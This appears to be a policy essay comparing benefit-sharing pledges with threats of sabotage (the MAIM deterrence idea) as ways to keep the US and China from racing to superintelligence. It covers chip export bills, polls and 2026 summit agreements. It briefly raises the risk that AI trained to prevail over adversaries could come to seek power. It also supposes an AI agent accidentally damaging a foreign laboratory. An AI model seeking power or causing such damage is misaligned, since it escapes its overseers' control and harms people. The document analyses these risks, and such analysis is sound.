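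Barnett and Scher list benefit-sharing and credible pledges of non-aggression among the measures that might help states move from threats to a verified agreement. They also warn that the United States and China might rush towards superintelligence for economic reasons even if they convinced each other that neither sought dominance. A promised share could add to this danger, because the trailing state would profit from the leader's progress and might stop urging it to slow down. The agreement would therefore need to limit the leader's work as well as provide payments.

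### How each could undermine the other

If fear of sabotage leads a state to hide and harden its AI projects, inspectors will find it harder to check whether the state has earned its share, and rivals will find it harder to carry out their threat. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if AI projects became resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, deterrence would depend on threatening missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable.

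States could reduce this problem by agreeing on openness before they have much to hide. Barnett and Scher suggest banning data centres in bunkers or on submarines, and tracking the location of AI chips early. The leader could pay separately for this openness and stop paying a state as soon as it turned inspectors away. That might be enough for a state that was only moderately worried, but one that expected an attack would probably give up the money. This is the most serious conflict between promises and threats, because secrecy weakens both.

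If the trailing state bombed the leader's data centres, it might also stop the AI services that were supposed to pay for its share. It could instead corrupt the training of a new model and leave existing services running. Its share in the leader's profits would give it a good reason to choose this narrower kind of sabotage. The leader might try to exploit that incentive by making the trailing state so dependent on the payments that it no longer dared to attack anything. This would weaken the guarantee described earlier.

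The benefits the leader shares could also weaken the threat of sabotage. An AI that finds flaws in hospital software can also help protect a secret AI project from hackers. In the table, cutting the chance of successful sabotage from 30 to 20 percent is enough to make the state race again. The leader can limit this danger by sharing money or the narrow, revocable services described earlier. It could also withdraw those services as a penalty, without attacking. However, a trailing state that worries mainly about its security might reject an offer that left out the tools it needed to defend itself.

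Some governments would see any payment to a state that can sabotage them as a ransom. Suppose a state can put 10 units of the leader's income at risk, and the leader pays it 10 not to attack. The state might then spend 3 on better cyberweapons, put 20 at risk and demand 20. Other states might copy it. The leader could respond by paying only for limits that inspectors can check, under a formula that ignores a state's ability to do damage. This would reduce the incentive to make threats but not remove it, because states that could do the leader no harm would have little influence over the formula.

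Finally, MAIM requires security weak enough for rivals to sabotage a project, and weak security also makes it easier for them to steal from it. A state that can already copy the leader's models has less reason to accept limits in return for access to them. But disabling a project and copying it can require different kinds of access. States could protect their model weights as well as possible while leaving power supplies exposed, or agree on an off-switch that revealed nothing about the model. Without such a switch, protecting the weights would make rivals rely more on visible physical attacks, which are more likely to start a war than covert tampering.

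### Deterrence and cooperation as alternatives to racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider deterrence and cooperation together, as alternatives to racing for AGI. They argue that a government that expects its rival to race doesn't have to race too, because it can make the rival less likely to race, either by threatening to stop its project or by working with it on shared limits.

They think deterrence and cooperation may complement each other, because deterrence would give states more time to make AI safe and cooperation would help them use that time better. For example, suppose states have two years before they build dangerous AI and make one unit of safety progress a year. If deterrence extends the time to five years, they make five units of progress instead of two. If cooperation instead doubles the pace, they make four. With both, they make ten.

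In their final payoff table, mutual restraint is worth 5 to each state, racing alone is worth 3, a race between both states is worth 1, and being left behind is worth 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in three chance that its rival will. Before they count the benefits of deterrence and cooperation, mutual restraint is worth only 3, the same as racing alone, so a state should hold back only if it is certain that its rival will. They caution that only the ranking of the outcomes matters, not the exact numbers.

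They say both approaches make restraint more valuable, but a threat of sabotage would more naturally make racing alone less valuable. If the threat lowered that payoff from 3 to 1 and the value of restraint stayed at 3, the state would again need to see a one in three chance that the other state would cooperate. If cooperation also raised the value of restraint to 5, a one in five chance would be enough. Like the earlier illustration, this assumes that the threat doesn't reduce the benefits of cooperation.

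Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that deterrence could create enough hostility to prevent most cooperation. They also doubt that deterrence can last forever, because better algorithms and chips will eventually let states make progress without huge data centres. A long standoff might also make AI more dangerous if rivals trained their systems to prevail over powerful adversaries and this encouraged the systems to seek power. This last concern is more speculative, because they admit that states may train AI to favour their own interests anyway.

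They conclude that states should pursue cooperation with determination, but they are unsure whether states should pursue deterrence. They use "cooperation" mainly to mean agreed limits, verification and joint safety work, so their conclusion only indirectly supports promising a rival a share of the benefits in return for restraint.

### Which should come first

In the example, neither the promise nor the threat is enough on its own, so if the leader introduces them one at a time, the trailing state has a reason to race until both are in place.

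Starting with threats is faster, because a state can prepare sabotage without negotiating a treaty. Hendrycks and colleagues also envisage threats coming first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence is especially worth considering if there is strong evidence that a catastrophe or a rival's dominance is near. But the threats may lead the trailing state to hide its projects and distrust the leader before any benefits are offered. A later offer would then have to overcome that distrust.

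If the leader offers to share benefits before it threatens sabotage, the offer could bring inspectors in before either side has begun planning attacks. The offer is more likely to succeed while AGI is far away and a state gives up less by waiting. But the trailing state might take the early payments and keep racing. If the leader then threatened sabotage, the trailing state could reasonably complain that the leader had changed the terms, and might expect it to change them again.

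A single agreement could set out the limits, the payments, the penalties for violations and a pledge not to attack states that comply. The trailing state could then compare everything it would gain from restraint with everything it would lose by racing, as in the row of the table where the combination works. Nuclear diplomacy offers some support for this, since Mehta found that states were most likely to abandon weapons programmes when others both threatened sanctions and offered rewards. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also think that limited penalties that both sides have accepted in advance are unlikely to increase the risk of military escalation.

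Such an agreement could take years to negotiate, and AI might advance faster than the talks. Governments could begin with a smaller version, in which the leading state pays for reports on the location of AI chips and both sides pledge not to attack data centres that inspectors have cleared. They could add larger payments and stricter limits later. Penalties could also start small, with a suspended payment for a late report and loss of access for repeated violations. Both sides would reserve sabotage for an intelligence recursion that continued after a warning.

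The agreement should not distribute most of the benefits early. Tan argues that verification can slow a race while states are developing AGI but becomes less stable near the end, when one of them could break out and win. A large remaining share would give each state a reason to stay in the agreement at that stage, if it still believed the other would deliver that share.

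## Which approach can last in domestic politics

An agreement that holds back a large share of the benefits until late in the race has to outlast the governments that signed it. A threat of sabotage also has to last, but it has different domestic political requirements. The table compares these requirements for the United States, which would probably be the country providing the benefits.

| | Promised share | Threat of sabotage |
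|---|---|---|
| What voters see | Money, chips or services going to a rival | Very little until someone attacks |
| Who has to keep agreeing | Congress, if taxpayers fund it | A few leaders, and the committees that oversee secret budgets |
| Who gains at home | Exporters, and people who fear a race | Intelligence agencies and cyber commands |
| Who loses at home | AI companies, and others who want the money | Owners and customers of exposed data centres |
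| What a new government can do | Stop paying | Keep the weapons but change when it would use them |

### Ten years of votes

An American treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, so 34 senators can block one. In 1999 the Senate rejected the nuclear test ban treaty by 51 votes to 48, three years after the United States became the first country to sign it. A president can avoid the Senate by making an executive agreement, but the next president can then end it alone, as Trump did with the Iran nuclear deal.

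Congress also controls the funding and usually approves it a year at a time. It has used this power to limit cooperation with China. Since 2011, the Wolf Amendment, a clause in the annual spending laws, has stopped NASA from spending money on bilateral projects with China without special permission.

A promise that depends on yearly votes can fail even if each vote is likely to pass. In the earlier example, the trailing state held back only if it saw at least a 62.5 percent chance of being paid. Suppose the whole share is due after ten yearly votes, and losing any one of them ends the deal. If each vote has a 90 percent chance of passing, the deal has about a 35 percent chance of lasting. Each vote would have to be over 95 percent likely to pass before the trailing state would accept.

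Ten equal payments that the recipient keeps would help a little. If each vote had a 90 percent chance of passing, the trailing state could expect to receive 59 percent of the total, and it would accept if that chance were about 91 percent. But paying that much early leaves less incentive to keep the agreement at the end.

Congress could instead pass a permanent appropriation, like the one that funds Social Security benefits. The money would then go out every year unless Congress changed the law, and a president who supported the deal could veto the change. Passing the law would be harder, since opponents would know the payments would be difficult to stop.

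The Marshall Plan, which Justen offers as a precedent for sharing AI benefits, was easier to get through Congress than payments to China would be, because those payments would go to the rival itself. Many members supported the plan in 1948 because they wanted to keep Western Europe out of Soviet control.

### Selling chips to China

The dispute over chip exports shows how hard it can be to defend a benefit even when the rival pays for it. In 2025 Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, lobbied with White House support against the Gain AI Act, which would have given American companies first claim on advanced chips. Congress dropped the measure from that year's defence bill. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that by early December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to put three tougher measures in the next one:

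- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months, and make it harder for Chinese companies to rent such chips abroad.
- The Chip Security Act would require a way to track advanced chips sent overseas.
- The Match Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, including sales by companies in allied countries.

The measures were not yet law, but they were part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution said in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump wants more defence spending and continued funding for the war with Iran, so he will have to accept almost anything else in the bill.

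The bills had been in preparation for months and have support from both parties. House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, said agreement on limiting chip exports was growing, according to The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrat who is expected to replace him in January, promised to work to keep the measures in the final bill.

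The most advanced chip China is allowed to buy is the H200, one generation behind Blackwell. This resembles Justen's idea of offering a rival AI models that are one to three generations old. Trump appears to accept the principle of selling China older technology. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that he told Fox News that China might be able to buy Blackwell chips in two or three years, once better ones were available.

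Beijing has shown little interest in the older chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s as it tried to build its own chip industry (Reuters, carried by AsiaOne in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Nvidia has since stopped selling H200s in China. China could therefore find an offer of older technology too small even if Congress considered it too generous.

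Chip sales are an imperfect test of benefit-sharing. China pays for the chips but doesn't have to limit its own AI work, and a benefit-sharing deal that required such limits and allowed inspections to check them would give American supporters a better argument. But chip sales earn money for an American company, while a promised share would cost American companies money.

One of the three measures, chip tracking, might even help a later agreement, whose inspectors would need to know where advanced chips are. Congress seems willing to require tracking to stop smuggling. An industry group that Nvidia belonged to had called tracking untested and perhaps impossible, but days before the bills advanced, Nvidia announced that some of its cloud customers outside the United States would have to use software that can track its chips. This tracking would give Washington information about American chips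 abroad. A mutual agreement would also have to give Beijing information about chips inside the United States, which Congress would find much harder to accept.

### Companies own most of the gains

A government can promise other states only the benefits of AI that it controls. Justen concedes in *Sharing the AI Windfall* that the gains from AI may continue to go mostly to companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The government would then gain mainly extra tax revenue, which would be much less useful in diplomacy than control of the technology.

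Suppose American AI companies earn $1 trillion in profits and pay the full federal corporate tax rate of 21 percent, so the Treasury collects $210 billion. If the United States has promised China 10 percent of the profits, it owes $100 billion, nearly half of what it has collected. American voters who had lost their jobs to AI would have a strong claim to the same money.

Raising more money from the companies would give them a reason to fight the agreement, and they are rich and well connected. Senator Jim Banks, who sponsored the Gain AI Act, says Nvidia spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat that one bill.

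But Nvidia was fighting for the right to sell to China. A company may welcome an agreement that opens a market to it, such as one that guarantees a rival state access to American models at a fair price, and may keep defending that agreement after an election. However, the rival would value the right to buy AI services less than a share of the profits, particularly if its own companies offered something similar.

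China's government has more direct control over its companies. For instance, it blocked Meta's purchase of an AI agent company with Chinese founders. Under a sharing agreement, China would mostly have to show restraint, and its leaders could, without a public vote, order companies to stop certain research. That makes China's side of the agreement easier to carry out, although foreigners would have more trouble checking whether the companies had obeyed.

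### Voters who want slower AI

Many Americans would accept slower AI progress. In April and May 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 adults which of two goals the government should put first. Eighty percent chose keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9 percent chose developing AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Gallup ran the survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by Eric Schmidt, who co-wrote the MAIM proposal. In a survey of 2,000 adults published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, 64 percent said that superhuman AI should wait until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be built.

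Neither question mentioned paying a rival, signing a treaty, leaving American data centres open to attack, or what China would do in the meantime. The answers are good evidence that voters would tolerate limits at home, but they are of little use for judging support for the two proposals.

Payments abroad are also easy to attack because people overestimate them. In polls by KFF, a health policy organisation, Americans have guessed on average that foreign aid is about a quarter of the federal budget, when the real figure is around 1 percent. Voters might well think a small payment to China was huge.

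AI became a major issue in the 2026 midterm elections, mostly because of its domestic effects. An Associated Press report in Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026) describes candidates from both parties distancing themselves from data centres as voters worried about farmland, water and electricity bills. Former president Barack Obama advised Democrats to campaign on safety, children and jobs. Politicians can act on these concerns without offering China anything.

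Trump went against this mood. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on companies and governments to slow down, and the heads of several rival companies publicly agreed. Trump replied the next day that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). Johnson warned that China would overtake the United States if Congress imposed a moratorium. Later that month Trump promised never to stifle AI and announced a voluntary accord under which AI companies would review their own safety and accept outside reviews.

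Anyone who rejects a pause because of rivalry with China has even more reason to reject promising China a share of AGI's benefits. An agreement that also stopped China's most dangerous work would weaken this objection, but a president would first have to convince voters that China was complying.

### The charge of blackmail

Wildeford and Delaney point out that if Washington negotiated because China had threatened its AI projects, critics could accuse it of weakness and of giving in to blackmail. People might believe the charge even if the agreement was good for the United States, so a president might refuse a settlement that both countries needed. They also warn that fear of war might push Washington into a settlement it should refuse.

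Political scientists use the term "audience costs" for the support a leader loses at home by making a threat and then backing down. In a survey experiment that Michael Tomz published in 2007, Americans read about a country invading its neighbour. Disapproval of the president was about 16 percentage points higher if he had threatened to intervene and then did nothing than if he had stayed out from the start. A president who publicly threatened to sabotage a Chinese project would run the same risk. He would therefore have a reason to keep the threat vague, even though this would make it harder for China to know what would trigger sabotage.

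Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found in 2012 that Americans punished a president less for backing down when he said that new information had changed his mind. An inspection report clearing a Chinese project could provide such information.

Public support for a concession also depends on who makes it. In *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (2019), Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks found that Americans were more willing to support conciliation from a president known as a hawk than from one known as a dove. A president who constantly talks about beating China may therefore be better placed to make a deal than one who has always wanted it. But a hawkish reputation doesn't prevent opposition. While Trump was preparing to host Chinese president Xi Jinping in September, Senate Democrats held a news conference to pressure him over his dealings with Xi.

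China's leaders have to think about public opinion too. In survey experiments on territorial disputes, published in 2019, Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe found that Chinese citizens disapproved more of inaction if their government had explicitly threatened force. They approved of vague, tough talk even when the government did not act on it, and they were more accepting of restraint if the government said that restraint would lead to success later.

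If people reacted the same way to a dispute over AI, Beijing could gain popularity from vague warnings about American projects, and Washington might be right to discount them. Beijing might also defend a pause in its own AI work as a chance to build up strength, which would reassure Chinese citizens but sound to Americans like a plan to cheat.

The public in each country can hear what the other country's media report. When Washington agreed to hold talks on AI, Chinese state media and commentators claimed that Washington had asked for the talks because it feared China was winning, according to Asia Times (2026). An offer of payments from Washington would invite the same claim, and American opponents of the deal would quote it.

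### A threat that is easier to keep than its limits

A state can prepare to sabotage a rival's AI projects without a treaty or any payment that voters can see, and no company loses anything until an attack happens. The money can come from secret budgets, and the agencies that receive it have an interest in continuing the programme.

MAIM requires more than this, because each state also has to leave its own projects exposed to sabotage. A president would have to explain to companies, their investors and millions of customers why the government did not want the companies' data centres fully protected from China. Trump has taken the opposite position, promising to "cherish" the industry and "watch over it" in a post quoted by Khaleej Times' *Trump says he will create 'AI Force'* (2026). Any later president who left the industry open to attack would be held responsible for the damage.

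Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative that would win domestic support more easily. The United States could threaten massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects, protect them as well as possible, and hide their progress. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines. It would also preserve the chance of an American victory, which some officials may not want to give up.

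Domestic politics therefore favours keeping the ability to attack while dropping the restraints meant to make it safe. If both countries did this, each would have weapons aimed at the other's AI projects and would increasingly fear that those weapons would soon stop working. China's leaders would face less open criticism for leaving their data centres exposed, but they are unlikely to do so if the United States protects its own.

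Local opposition to data centres could help a little. Hendrycks and colleagues want them far from cities, and many communities already want them elsewhere because of their noise and their use of water and power. But Trump suggested in September that continued opposition would force companies to build overseas. Attackers could then reach some American data centres more easily, and the host countries would have to accept the risk of an attack.

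### When governments change

American and Chinese talks on AI show how much can depend on who is in office, even when no money or power is at stake. Officials from the two countries first held such talks in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Little further cooperation followed, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, and Trump and Xi did not agree to start a new dialogue until May 2026, 16 months after Trump took office.

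The present calm depends heavily on Trump and Xi. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen in November that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Trump has two years left in the White House, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* points out. His officials disagree about how hard to press China over chips, which gives Beijing a reason to protect its relationship with him personally.

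A promise from Xi Jinping may last longer than one from an American president, because he does not face competitive elections and China removed its limit on presidential terms in 2018. But he is 73, and China has no settled procedure for replacing him. It also has no opposition party that could expose a secret breach or hold the government to its promise.

Frequent changes of government in the United States are a problem for benefit-sharing because the United States is the side that would have to keep sharing the benefits. China would have to judge whether presidents it has never dealt with would honour the bargain. How the United States treats its allies will affect that judgement. Justen notes that abandoning NATO commitments would make later American promises less believable.

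A threat of sabotage survives elections more easily than a promise to share benefits, because a new president inherits the cyberweapons and the people who know how to use them. But the new president may have a different idea of when to use those weapons. A rival would then have to learn the new president's limits, and might do so by crossing one.

Laws are harder to undo than presidential decisions. If the AI Overwatch Act passes, Congress will have more power over exports of advanced chips, and a president will be less free to offer them in a bargain. But an offer approved by Congress would be worth more to China, because the people best able to stop it later would already support it.

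### What the two governments have agreed so far

At their Washington summit in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a direct channel for reporting serious AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue on AI. On 10 November, Bessent said the two countries also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He warned against illusions about the countries' differences. On 19 November, in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI.

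The chip dispute continued throughout. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted exports that let Chinese companies use advanced American chips in other countries' data centres, and China threatened countermeasures. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* observes that the separate board the two governments created to negotiate tariffs seems to cover only "non-sensitive goods", which leaves out advanced chips and AI.

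VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship can bear. China is behind but near enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. In the same article, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says the incident channel would first require each government to make its own large AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to tell each other about. In the United States, mandatory reporting would go beyond the voluntary accord Trump announced in September.

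Farm trade has been easier. In Shenzhen, Trump said he would ask Xi to do more for American farmers. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group said in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that a farm deal could help Trump at home, particularly in agricultural states, after his party's losses in the midterms. A sharing agreement would probably need a similar domestic benefit. If China bought American crops or energy as part of the bargain, some voters and members of Congress would have a reason unrelated to AI to defend the agreement.

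Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. The incident channel is a modest result, but it has a good chance of surviving an election because it doesn't require either government to pay the other or leave a data centre exposed to sabotage. It could also help if an American AI agent accidentally damaged a Chinese laboratory, because Washington could report the accident before Beijing decided it was sabotage.
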